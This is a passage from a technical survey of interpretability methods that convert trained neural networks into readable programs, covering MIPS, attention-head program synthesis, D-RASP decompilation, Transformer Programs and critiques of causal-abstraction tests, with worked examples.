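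Once the states have labels, f and g become lookup tables, and symbolic regression searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them. For bits, MIPS writes out every combination of inputs that gives a 1, checks whether the result depends only on how many inputs are 1, and keeps the shortest correct formula. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then every expression of up to six symbols.

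### Adding two binary numbers

For binary addition, the network receives one bit of each number at a time, lowest first. The smallest network the search found has two hidden dimensions and one layer of four ReLU units, or roughly 30 weights in all. Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states and found four tight clusters.

Four clusters and four possible pairs of input bits give a lookup table with 16 rows. There are 24 ways to label the clusters with two bits. Under the labelling that MIPS chose, one bit is the latest output and the other is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to two or more. The previous output then has no effect on what happens next, and the table shrinks to four rows:

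| Number of ones among the carry and the two input bits | New output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The core of the printed program, where `a` is the output bit, `b` the carry, `c` and `d` the input bits and `^` means XOR, is:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

To add 3 and 1, the program reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The first two pairs each give an output of 0 and a carry of 1, and the third gives an output of 1 with no carry. The answer, read from the highest bit down, is 100, or 4 in decimal. This method is the ripple-carry adder, the binary form of column addition. The network learned to use a carry bit even though its training data contained only inputs and sums.

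### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved if the printed program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, as example lists of ten numbers with three attempts each, and it solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is now dated, and even at the time the researchers warned that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, because language models can write many complicated programs that are far beyond MIPS.

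In all 30 failures, MIPS failed to extract a program from a working network, because the researchers had already discarded any task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. They describe two main causes. In some networks the hidden states are nearly discrete, but noise or non-linearity puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fits it. The network for |current number| − |previous number| failed in this way, although a person looking at the table could still guess the rule. Other networks store information as continuous quantities, which a finite state machine cannot represent. The tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far failed for this reason.

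The network sizes listed in the paper also suggest that MIPS works better on networks without ReLU units. Of the 62 networks, 23 have none, which makes both f and g linear. MIPS solved 21 of these, including all the tasks that recall an earlier number or add up recent ones. It solved only 11 of the 39 networks with ReLU units. Size alone does not explain the difference. The network for addition in base 3 has only one more ReLU unit than the binary adder, yet MIPS could not recover its program. AlgZoo, a later collection of small trained networks, also includes recurrent ones with a few hundred weights that nobody has fully explained.

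### What the printed code explains

A program can give the right answers without having anything to do with the network, but a MIPS program closely follows how the network's state changes between steps. Its variables are labels for the network's hidden states, and its formulas have to reproduce the transitions between them. If the clusters are tight and the lookup table is complete, the program and the network go through the same states in the same order.

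Within a step, the formulas match only the network's behaviour. In the adder, four ReLU units help compute the next state. The two printed lines are the shortest formulas that MIPS found for the result, and they do not describe what any of the four units does. The label "carry" is also partly a choice. All 24 labellings rename the same four states, so an interchange intervention on the hidden state could not distinguish between them. MIPS used this one because it made the code short.

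The task of taking the "and" of two bits needs only `c and d`, but MIPS printed a program with two state variables and a six-clause formula. Tracing the program shows that when exactly one bit is on, `a` records whether both bits of the previous pair were off, but this information never affects an output. A method that looked only at behaviour would have no reason to include it, so it probably reflects something left over in the network's hidden states.

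The whole approach faces an older objection. Researchers have extracted finite state machines from recurrent networks since the early 1990s, usually by clustering hidden states, and Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the machine may be an artefact of the clustering. Two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and states that lie close together may not. In a network with three hidden units, Kolen started 1,000 states within 0.01 of a common point. By step 17 they had split between two different outputs, and by step 50 they had spread across the network's whole range. Kolen also showed that the way an observer divides up a continuous system can change how complex it appears. For example, recording the position of a dot on a spinning wheel as "left" or "right" produces sequences from one class of formal language, while using three regions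 produces sequences from a more complex class.

For some tasks, there are good reasons to think the states are real. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite state machine can recognise) must organise its states to correspond to that machine. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) recovered faithful machines from networks trained on each language in a standard benchmark.

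van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched such states form. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to report whether a sequence of up to ten bits contained an odd number of ones. At first the network gave each sequence its own state. Then states began to merge, and once their number became finite, the network was correct on sequences of any length, which the researchers tested up to 10,000 bits. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output, so they meet the standard that Kolen set. The final machine still had far more than the two states the task needs, because some equivalent states never merged. With too little data or large starting weights, merging did not happen at all, and the network performed at chance on sequences of 100 bits. Whether a finite state machine is a true description therefore depends on how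 training went, as well as on the task.

Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to show that the printed program for the binary adder correctly adds every pair of 10-bit numbers, including those outside the test set. The proof would extend to the network only if someone also showed that the hidden states always stay within their four clusters. Anyone who only wants a reliable adder can run the program and discard the network, and Kolen accepts that the network's actual dynamics may not matter in this case. But they do matter to someone who wants to understand a network that stays in use.

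In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by changing the network. Their Discrete Transformer keeps separate numbers in its residual stream instead of overlapping directions, and training gradually forces each attention head to copy from a single position. After training, the team identifies each head's pattern with statistical tests and fits formulas to the network's small MLPs. The method does about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks they share and also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values, but it needs a network built for the purpose.

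### Python programs that imitate attention heads

Networks that already exist and are far too large for exhaustive formula searches need a different approach. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ask a language model to write the code for one attention head at a time. They applied this to all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

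For each head, they record the attention weight from each token to every other token in a set of simple children's stories. They summarise the largest weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and ask a language model for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the full grid of attention weights. The function may use standard grammar-analysis tools. After scoring the first attempt, they show the model the function's best and worst cases and ask for one revision. The library came from fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150.

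The score is intersection over union (IoU). It compares the real and predicted weights at each cell of the grid, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the IoU is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. Because each token's attention adds up to 1, an IoU of 0.7 means that about 82% of the predicted attention overlaps with the head's real attention.

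Each head then gets the program in the library that fits it best. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the language model had written that program from another head's data. In TinyLlama, switching to the best-fitting programs raised the average IoU from 0.28 to 0.67. Hayes and colleagues see this as evidence that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. Many of the best-fitting programs are simple, and a large share mostly attend to the first token.

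The average fits are fairly good. In the paper's main text, the mean IoU of the best programs is 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. The fit is much worse for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens. In every model, a substantial fraction of heads score below 60%.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with programs, starting with the best-fitting heads. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing 25% of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. When they used programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.

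That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong pattern copies irrelevant information into the residual stream, which can do more harm than having no pattern. Zero ablation, which switches the same heads off, is a better comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs gave lower perplexity than zero ablation at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, which suggests that the first heads replaced were doing very little. On question-answering tests, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced, but zero ablation gave nearly the same scores until about half of all heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results in GPT-2 and Llama-3B are therefore the best evidence that the programs capture something the models use, though they come from the same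 kind of stories that the programs were fitted to.

### Imitating a pattern and reading the weights

Hayes and colleagues fit programs to the attention that a head produces on a sample of text, without inspecting the head's query and key weights. Quite different weights could produce the same attention on that sample, so a program that imitates the attention well does not establish how the head produces it. In the compiled transformer that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, by contrast, the entries of the attention matrix give the rule itself, which is that each position attends to every position up to its own.

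The programs also start from the raw sentence, whereas a real head computes its attention from the residual stream, which already contains information from earlier layers. A program might use a grammar parser to find the verb, while the head relies on a signal from an earlier layer or on word position. Running the model on one sentence and swapping in part of the residual stream from another could expose the difference. The head's attention might change, but the program's would not, because its input would still be the same sentence.

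The pattern also covers only where a head reads from. Hayes and colleagues leave the head's value and output weights in place, so even a program with a perfect IoU would show, for example, that a head reads from the previous token, but not what information it takes from that token.

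## Trained transformers turned into short programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues start from a transformer's weights instead of samples of its attention. They rewrite the whole of a small transformer, trained in the usual way, as a program, then cut the program down until a person can read it.

They wanted to test an idea about length generalisation, the ability of a network trained on short inputs to handle longer ones. Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. There is good evidence that having such a program correlates with length generalisation. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), for example, transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to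 500 if C-RASP, a counting dialect of RASP, could express the task, and got steadily worse if it could not. But this evidence concerns only accuracy, and the trained networks might have been computing their answers in some other way than by running such a program.

### Weights as tables of tokens and positions

Huang and colleagues translate each network into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP. Its `select` gives every pair of positions a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and its `aggregate` passes the scores through a softmax, as an attention head does. Every program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot encodings of each token and its position. The `project` operation turns a variable into scores for the next token.

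The main obstacle is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's values and divides by their standard deviation before each layer uses them. The divisor changes with the input, so one cannot simply multiply together the weight matrices on either side of it. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a trained constant. If this barely changes the network's outputs, they can prove that some D-RASP program computes the same function and write that program down from the weights.

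The first layer shows how. Before it, the residual stream at position i is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position:

```
x_i = E·token_i + P·pos_i
```

E has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and P has one for each position. If Q and K are a head's query and key weights, its score for reading from position s while at position i is

```
score(i, s) = x_iᵀ QᵀK x_s

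            = token_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token_s
            + token_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos_s
            + pos_iᵀ   (PᵀQᵀKE) token_s
            + pos_iᵀ   (PᵀQᵀKP) pos_s
```

Each bracket is a fixed matrix that becomes one `select` line in the program. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the vocabulary has 26 letters and four special markers, and there are 154 positions, so EᵀQᵀKP is a table with 30 rows and 154 columns. Because `token` and `pos` are one-hot, the multiplication looks up one entry. The entry in row "b" and column 7 is the amount the head adds to its score for position 7 when the current token is "b".

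These tables do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream changes E, P, Q and K, but the changes cancel in the products. Widening the stream does not enlarge the tables either.

The head then averages `token` and `pos` over the positions it reads from, which creates two new variables for later layers to use. The exact translation grows quickly because every head adds variables in this way. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by five, and the researchers double it again by giving the MLP a separate output for each of its inputs. After four layers, the original two variables have become 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it can use, which comes to about 16 million lines in the last layer alone. Huang and colleagues calculated from a formula that the whole translation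 would have 16,201,616 lines, but they never wrote it out.

### From millions of lines to a few

Trainable gates prune the network in stages, first removing connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then individual paths through the surviving connections, and finally single `select` lines. Training rewards the pruned network for matching the original's output probabilities and penalises it for each connection it keeps. Where a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the missing input.

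Next, the researchers try replacing each remaining matrix with named patterns from a small library, and keep a replacement if the program still agrees with the network almost as often as before. The pattern `k==q` has large numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which selects positions whose value equals the current one. `k==q-1` has the diagonal shifted by one, so it selects the previous position. The researchers treat MLPs similarly, with a library of simple functions.

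The 16-million-line network, which finds the most frequent letter, shrank to three lines, given here in simplified notation:

```
1. shares = aggregate(all, token)
2. scores = project(shares, k==q, ignoring markers)
3. answer = softmax(scores)
```

The word `all` in line 1 means no `select` line remained, so the head reads equally from every token so far. Suppose the input is "obro" between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, `shares` holds 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b", "r" and the two markers. Line 2 multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and ignores the markers, so "o" scores about 3,333 and the other two letters about 1,667 each. The softmax then gives "o" nearly all the probability. A smaller one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, reduced to an equivalent program.

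Copying a list of numbers in which none repeats takes two heads. The network has two layers with one head each. In its program, each `select` names a variable at the current position, then one at the position the head might read from:

```
1. one_back  = select(pos, pos, k==q-1)
2. label     = aggregate(one_back, token)
3. match     = select(token, label, k==q, or k==start at a marker)
4. found     = aggregate(match, token)
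5. scores    = project(found, k==q, ignoring markers)
6. constants = project(bias)
7. answer    = softmax(scores + constants)
```

Lines 1 and 2 describe the first head, which labels each position with the token before it. Lines 3 and 4 describe the second head. It looks for a position whose label equals the current token and retrieves the token there. If the network has read 1, 3, 4, 2 and a separator, it writes the copy as follows:

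| Current token | Line 3 looks for a token that follows | Line 4 retrieves | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the start marker | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | the separator | end marker |

In the last row, line 5 ignores the separator, so no number gets a high score. The constants in line 6 slightly favour the end marker, so the program outputs it. Researchers had already found this pair of heads, known as an induction head, in language models, and theorists had predicted it for this task. The procedure recovered it without anyone having to look for it.

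Huang and colleagues could replace only 34% of `select` matrices, 30% of `project` matrices and 19% of MLP operations with named patterns. One network recognises brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. Its attention gives each symbol's share of the input so far, not its count, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share represents a count of one. After "aaaa", the shares are 0.8 for "a" and 0.2 for the start marker. The difference between the shares of "a" and "b" is then four times the marker's share, so the network does not allow another opening bracket. An MLP applies this rule. No function in the library matched the MLP, so they worked out the rule from samples of its inputs and outputs.

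### Which networks became programs

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). Training inputs had lengths up to 50, and test inputs up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of inputs of length 101 to 150 right. To judge decompilation, they measured match accuracy, the percentage of random inputs up to length 150 on which a program gave the same predictions as the network at every position that mattered for the task. They counted decompilation as successful if a program's match accuracy was at least 90%.

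For each task, the table shows the network that generalised best:

| Tasks | Best network generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a generalising network were binary addition, parity (whether the number of ones is even) and copying strings with repeated symbols. The comparison on algorithmic tasks covered 31 networks, including alternative architectures and snapshots from partway through training. All 13 that generalised became programs, and none of the other 18 did.

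The result for formal languages is a little weaker than nine successes suggest, because three of the nine programs use no attention. Two look up which symbols may follow the current one, and the third, for strings made up only of ones, always gives the same output.

### How closely the programs follow the weights

Match accuracy measures behaviour, and a high score is easier to reach for networks that generalise. If a network is right 99% of the time, any correct program will agree with it at least 99% of the time, however the network works internally. To match a network that fails on long inputs, a program has to reproduce its mistakes. Some of the link between generalisation and decompilation could therefore result from how decompilation is scored.

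Huang and colleagues found their list-copying program by removing parts of an exact translation of the network, rather than by searching freely for a program that copies lists. The translation's tables came from the network's own weights, and what was left could still copy. This is stronger evidence than the match alone, because it would be surprising if a network that worked in some other way happened to contain such a program.

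Later steps make the program depend less directly on the original weights. The researchers train the constants that replace pruned inputs and layer-normalisation divisors to help the program match the network. When they split an MLP, they fit new MLPs to reproduce the original's effect. They also further train any matrix without a named replacement to make it sparse, with whole-number entries. This training uses the loss on the original task, so it favours correct answers over agreement with the network, but it stops if that agreement drops too far.

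Average match accuracy stayed at 95% after the parts were named, but it fell substantially for some networks. For one network that solves three interleaved majority votes, it fell from 92% after pruning to 80% in the final program, and for one of the counting networks it fell from 94% to 86%. Both readable programs are below the researchers' 90% standard for faithfulness.

Interchange interventions could test the programs more directly. In the copying example, the first head's output at "4" should record that 3 came before it. Replacing that output with one from a list in which 4 follows 9 should stop the network from writing 4 after 3. Each line of the program implies a similar prediction about a particular head.

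The programs are fairly stable. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights to find the most frequent letter. Pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program.

### What a failure to decompile means

Huang and colleagues argue that when their method fails on a network that does not generalise, they have learned something about the network. It may rely on a tangle of heuristics, in which case no short program for it exists. As separate evidence, they report that when they restored the original layer normalisation and pruned again, most of the networks they had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections.

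The researchers also addressed part of the scoring problem. Six networks were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on long inputs. When the researchers required programs to match these networks only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. Those three had apparently been running something like a short program, which the requirement to reproduce their errors on long inputs had hidden. The three that still could not be decompiled are the best evidence for the researchers' view.

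Five networks could not be decompiled, even though they scored 100% at every length, because their layer normalisation could not be made linear. One of them recognises brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve and found similar algorithms each time, so the failure at three probably reflects a limit of the method rather than the lack of a simple algorithm in the network. Another network's language may fit the theory better, because C-RASP cannot express it and the network might have failed on a harder test set.

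Decompilation and generalisation are also less closely linked across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different starting points. They decompiled two of the interleaved-majority networks, although none of the ten generalised, and nine of the list-reversing networks, although only eight generalised. Three networks trained to copy strings with unique pairs of symbols generalised but could not be decompiled.

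These exceptions show that the link can be falsified, at least as a strict rule, but the explanation for failures is harder to test. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that the method applies only to networks that generalise and implement RASP algorithms. If every failure is taken as a sign that the network implements no such algorithm, no failure can count against the method. Researchers could test this explanation by building networks that run a known short program which stops working beyond length 50, for example with the training method behind InterpBench. If decompilation missed those programs, its failures on other networks would be weak evidence of what those networks do.

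The evidence for generalisation is also limited, because the tests stop at length 150. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that the theoretical guarantee for tasks in C-RASP holds only under an idealised model of learning. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that the string lengths needed to guarantee generalisation can grow faster than any computable function. In the network for brackets nested two deep, the head gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight. The network makes no errors up to length 150, but earlier work suggests that this imbalance may cause errors on much longer strings.

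Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because predicting its training text requires grammar, factual knowledge and much else. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads already found in language models are a reason to look for more.

### Networks trained to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead restricts the network before training, so that its weights can only describe a program. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, each head reads specified variables by a discrete matching rule, and each MLP acts as a lookup table. During training, every choice starts as a weighted mixture of options and gradually sharpens until one option remains. A fixed procedure then converts the trained network into Python.

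The code therefore describes the steps of the final network by construction, but the constraints make training harder. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports that a partly trained addition network got 90.5% of sums completely right while its choices were still mixtures. The program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. Earlier studies had scored each output token separately, so a program could score well while seldom getting a whole answer right. On the task of listing values from most to least frequent, the best program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers.

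Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find and fix a fault. One program labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. It scored 100% on its test sample, but when given a list of seven 4s, it labelled every 4 "six". The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example had needed one. The researchers then checked a second network with the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it got 42 wrong. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five new networks labelled every list correctly. They ran this check on the networks themselves, so the result does not depend on how well the code describes them.

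The code for frequency ranking was much harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. One line correctly counts four 4s. The program then multiplies this count by learned weights to score each possible second answer:

| Contribution to the second answer | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
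| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

This arithmetic is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why a count of four lowers the score for 3 by so much. Lee and colleagues explain individual errors like this one but do not claim to have recovered the whole ranking algorithm. A program can reproduce every step of a network and still leave part of the computation in unexplained numbers.

Later work has tried to make such networks easier to train or their programs shorter. In 2025, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son proposed Adaptive Transformer Programs to narrow the performance gap. Lee and colleagues tried training changes from that work and one other paper, with mixed results that varied between runs. They gained more by changing the training examples, which helped raise the share of completely correct sums from 2.7% to 76.3%.

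The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues is designed to yield short formulas instead of a literal transcript of the network. Each MLP usually takes only two numbers as input, which keeps its formula simple. Zhang and colleagues test attention heads for only two patterns: reading from a fixed distance back and picking the largest or smallest recent value. They leave out heads that fit neither, after finding that their contributions are negligible or redundant. The resulting programs are easier to read than a full transcript, but their formulas, like the named patterns in D-RASP, are fitted to the network's behaviour on sample inputs.

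## Several algorithms for one task and several explanations for one network

A task does not always determine which algorithm a network learns. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent letter in a string, and all ten reduced to the same program. But Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, found different algorithms for an even simpler task, computing the L1 norm of a list of 16 numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of the numbers' absolute values, so the L1 norm of (3, −2) is 5.

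### Three ways to add up absolute values

Liao and colleagues trained a hypernetwork to write the weights of these networks. Each generated network has 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 units and one output. Its units use swish, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

The hypernetwork starts with each weight's layer, the number of the input or output it connects to, and a few random values. Hidden units are not numbered. Over four rounds of processing, weights that connect to the same unit exchange information through attention heads. The hypernetwork then outputs the finished weights and biases. Because it applies the same operations to every weight, it produces repeated patterns much more easily than irregular ones. The researchers run the generated network on random inputs and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the error.

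Some good solutions may have no regular pattern, so the hypernetwork can also memorise values for particular weights. These values have to pass through a channel that measures how much information they carry. As Liao and colleagues explain in an appendix, training minimises

```
log(L + β·D)
```

where L is the generated network's error and D is the amount of information that passes through the channel. A high β discourages memorising, and a low β allows it. Another small network sets the hypernetwork's own parameters from β, so a single training run yields a whole family of networks, from simple to complex. Liao and colleagues repeated the training with 33 random seeds and found three algorithms, of which they had expected only the first.

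The double-sided algorithm uses two units per input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pudding algorithm uses the identity |x| = 2·ReLU(−x) + x, or its mirror image. For (3, −2), the ReLU terms give 0 and 4, the plain sum of the inputs is 1, and the total is 5. One unit can supply the plain sum for all the inputs, because ReLU(c + sum) − c equals the sum when the bias c is large enough to keep the unit above zero. The convexity algorithm only approximates the L1 norm. It gives the hidden units random weights and sums their activations, producing a surface that curves upwards roughly as the norm does.

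| Algorithm | Hidden units needed for 16 inputs | Pattern in the first layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Double-sided | 32 | Every input has a strong positive and a strong negative weight |
| Pudding | 17 | Strong weights, but not of both signs for every input |
| Convexity | Uses all 48 | No especially strong weights |

An exact double-sided network and an exact pudding network give the same output for every input, so telling them apart requires looking at their weights rather than their behaviour. Liao and colleagues first recognised the algorithms by eye, in drawings that pull strongly connected units together. They then defined two measures to sort the networks automatically. One is the size of the largest weight, which is low in convexity networks. To compute the other, double-sidedness, they take the weaker of each input's strongest positive and strongest negative weights, then divide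 the lowest of these values across all inputs by the median weight size. The networks fell roughly into three clusters, though the researchers drew the boundaries by hand. They relied on the weights instead of intervening on hidden units. This is fairly direct evidence, because with only one hidden layer the weights show exactly which inputs feed each unit.

The convexity algorithm always appeared first in training. Some runs then switched to the pudding or double-sided algorithm, and some switched from pudding to double-sided. At high β, networks often kept the convexity algorithm. Runs with different seeds could end with different algorithms, so the task and architecture did not determine which one a network learned.

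The pudding algorithm must also assign hidden units to inputs. Some hypernetworks memorised this assignment, which increased D. Others seemed to draw it at random each time, with D close to zero. When Liao and colleagues cut off the memorised values to check this, only hypernetworks of the random kind still produced working networks. Their method does not depend on having 16 inputs, so the researchers also used one hypernetwork to generate networks of other sizes, without retraining it. Many of these worked about as well as the original, including some with more inputs and correspondingly more hidden units. This is good evidence that the hypernetwork had learned a general way to build networks that compute the L1 norm.

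A network trained directly with Adam, a standard training method, had a lower error than the generated ones, but Liao and colleagues had only a hypothesis about how it works. They think it runs a messier variant of the pudding algorithm, in which several hidden units may handle one input and the remaining units respond to every input with different strengths. The three clean algorithms are therefore better evidence of which solutions are possible than of which ones ordinary training finds.

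### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when the weights are fixed, one network can have several explanations that pass the usual tests. The hand-built XOR network, with output h1 − 2·h2, is an example. Swapping the value of h1 supported the counting account over the logical one, because the network returned 2 where the logical account predicted 1. But if we treat the network as a classifier and record only whether its output exceeds one half, 2 and 1 both mean "yes". Both accounts then agree with the network on all six combinations of h1 (0, 1 or 2) and h2 (0 or 1).

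In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ties are by searching networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, trained to compute XOR from slightly noisy inputs. They searched in two ways, corresponding to the two usual strategies in the field.

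In the first search, they looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that got every validation example right. For each circuit, they tried to name every unit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. A set of names was valid if, for every unit, the 0s and 1s of the units feeding into it always determined whether it was 0 or 1. The circuits had 535.8 valid sets of names on average, or 45,543 in total.

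The second search started from two candidate algorithms, each a formula that builds XOR from simpler gates. It tried every way of assigning the formulas' intermediate values to groups of units and found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula. A perfect score in the standard interchange test therefore did not identify the algorithm or its location in this network.

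As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

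Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the output. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because a circuit with one superfluous unit counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the same formula in two places counts twice. The circuit search also tests only whether a part is sufficient on its own, and a stricter standard would eliminate many candidates. The finding that two different formulas both passed every swap is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues accept that large transformers may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with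 scale needs to show that it will.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to particular units, but trained networks often spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search handles such variables by learning an invertible map φ from a layer's activations to new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. To perform a swap, it applies φ to the activations from the base and source inputs, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to the edited base coordinates. The network then runs its remaining layers on the resulting activations. Researchers normally restrict φ to linear maps such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

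In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test becomes trivial without such a restriction, because for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some φ makes every swap succeed. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do, and that the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that every possible output can be reached from some activations in that layer.

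The map φ in the proof gives each activation vector that the network reaches a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the vector. One real number is enough for this because there are only countably many vectors to distinguish. The coordinate reserved for a variable therefore contains the variable's value, along with everything else about the input. A swap produces a code that mixes two inputs, which never happens in normal operation, so Sutter and colleagues can choose what the inverse of φ returns for it. They choose an unused activation vector from which the network goes on to give the answer the algorithm requires.

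In the earlier example of adding three numbers, swapping the sum of the first two from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) should produce 12. The inverse map can return a vector very close to the one the network reaches on (3, 4, 5), which also leads to 12. The swap then succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers, because the map has already computed the answer.

Finding such a map in practice is a separate problem. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible invertible networks to serve as φ and tested them on indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the trained models, only the two larger ones had learned the task. Even so, the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every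 size with random, untrained weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller trained models, though less accurately.

In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Random weights preserve nearly all the information about a sentence, so a powerful map can extract the order of the names and then steer the network to the right answer. A high score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

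In a separate experiment, small networks judged whether two pairs of items matched in the same way (both equal or both unequal). Every kind of map failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the items, with accuracy staying around 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network's activations seemed to contain the copied item. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

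### Narrowing the choice

One reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe that a network stores the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map rose with the model's performance, as one would expect if the match were real. They admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had itself learned part of the task.

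A linear restriction can also exclude true explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point to small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a single vector. These networks encode each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a size, so a linear map cannot separate the positions. They knew of no variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but that might partly reflect where researchers have looked.

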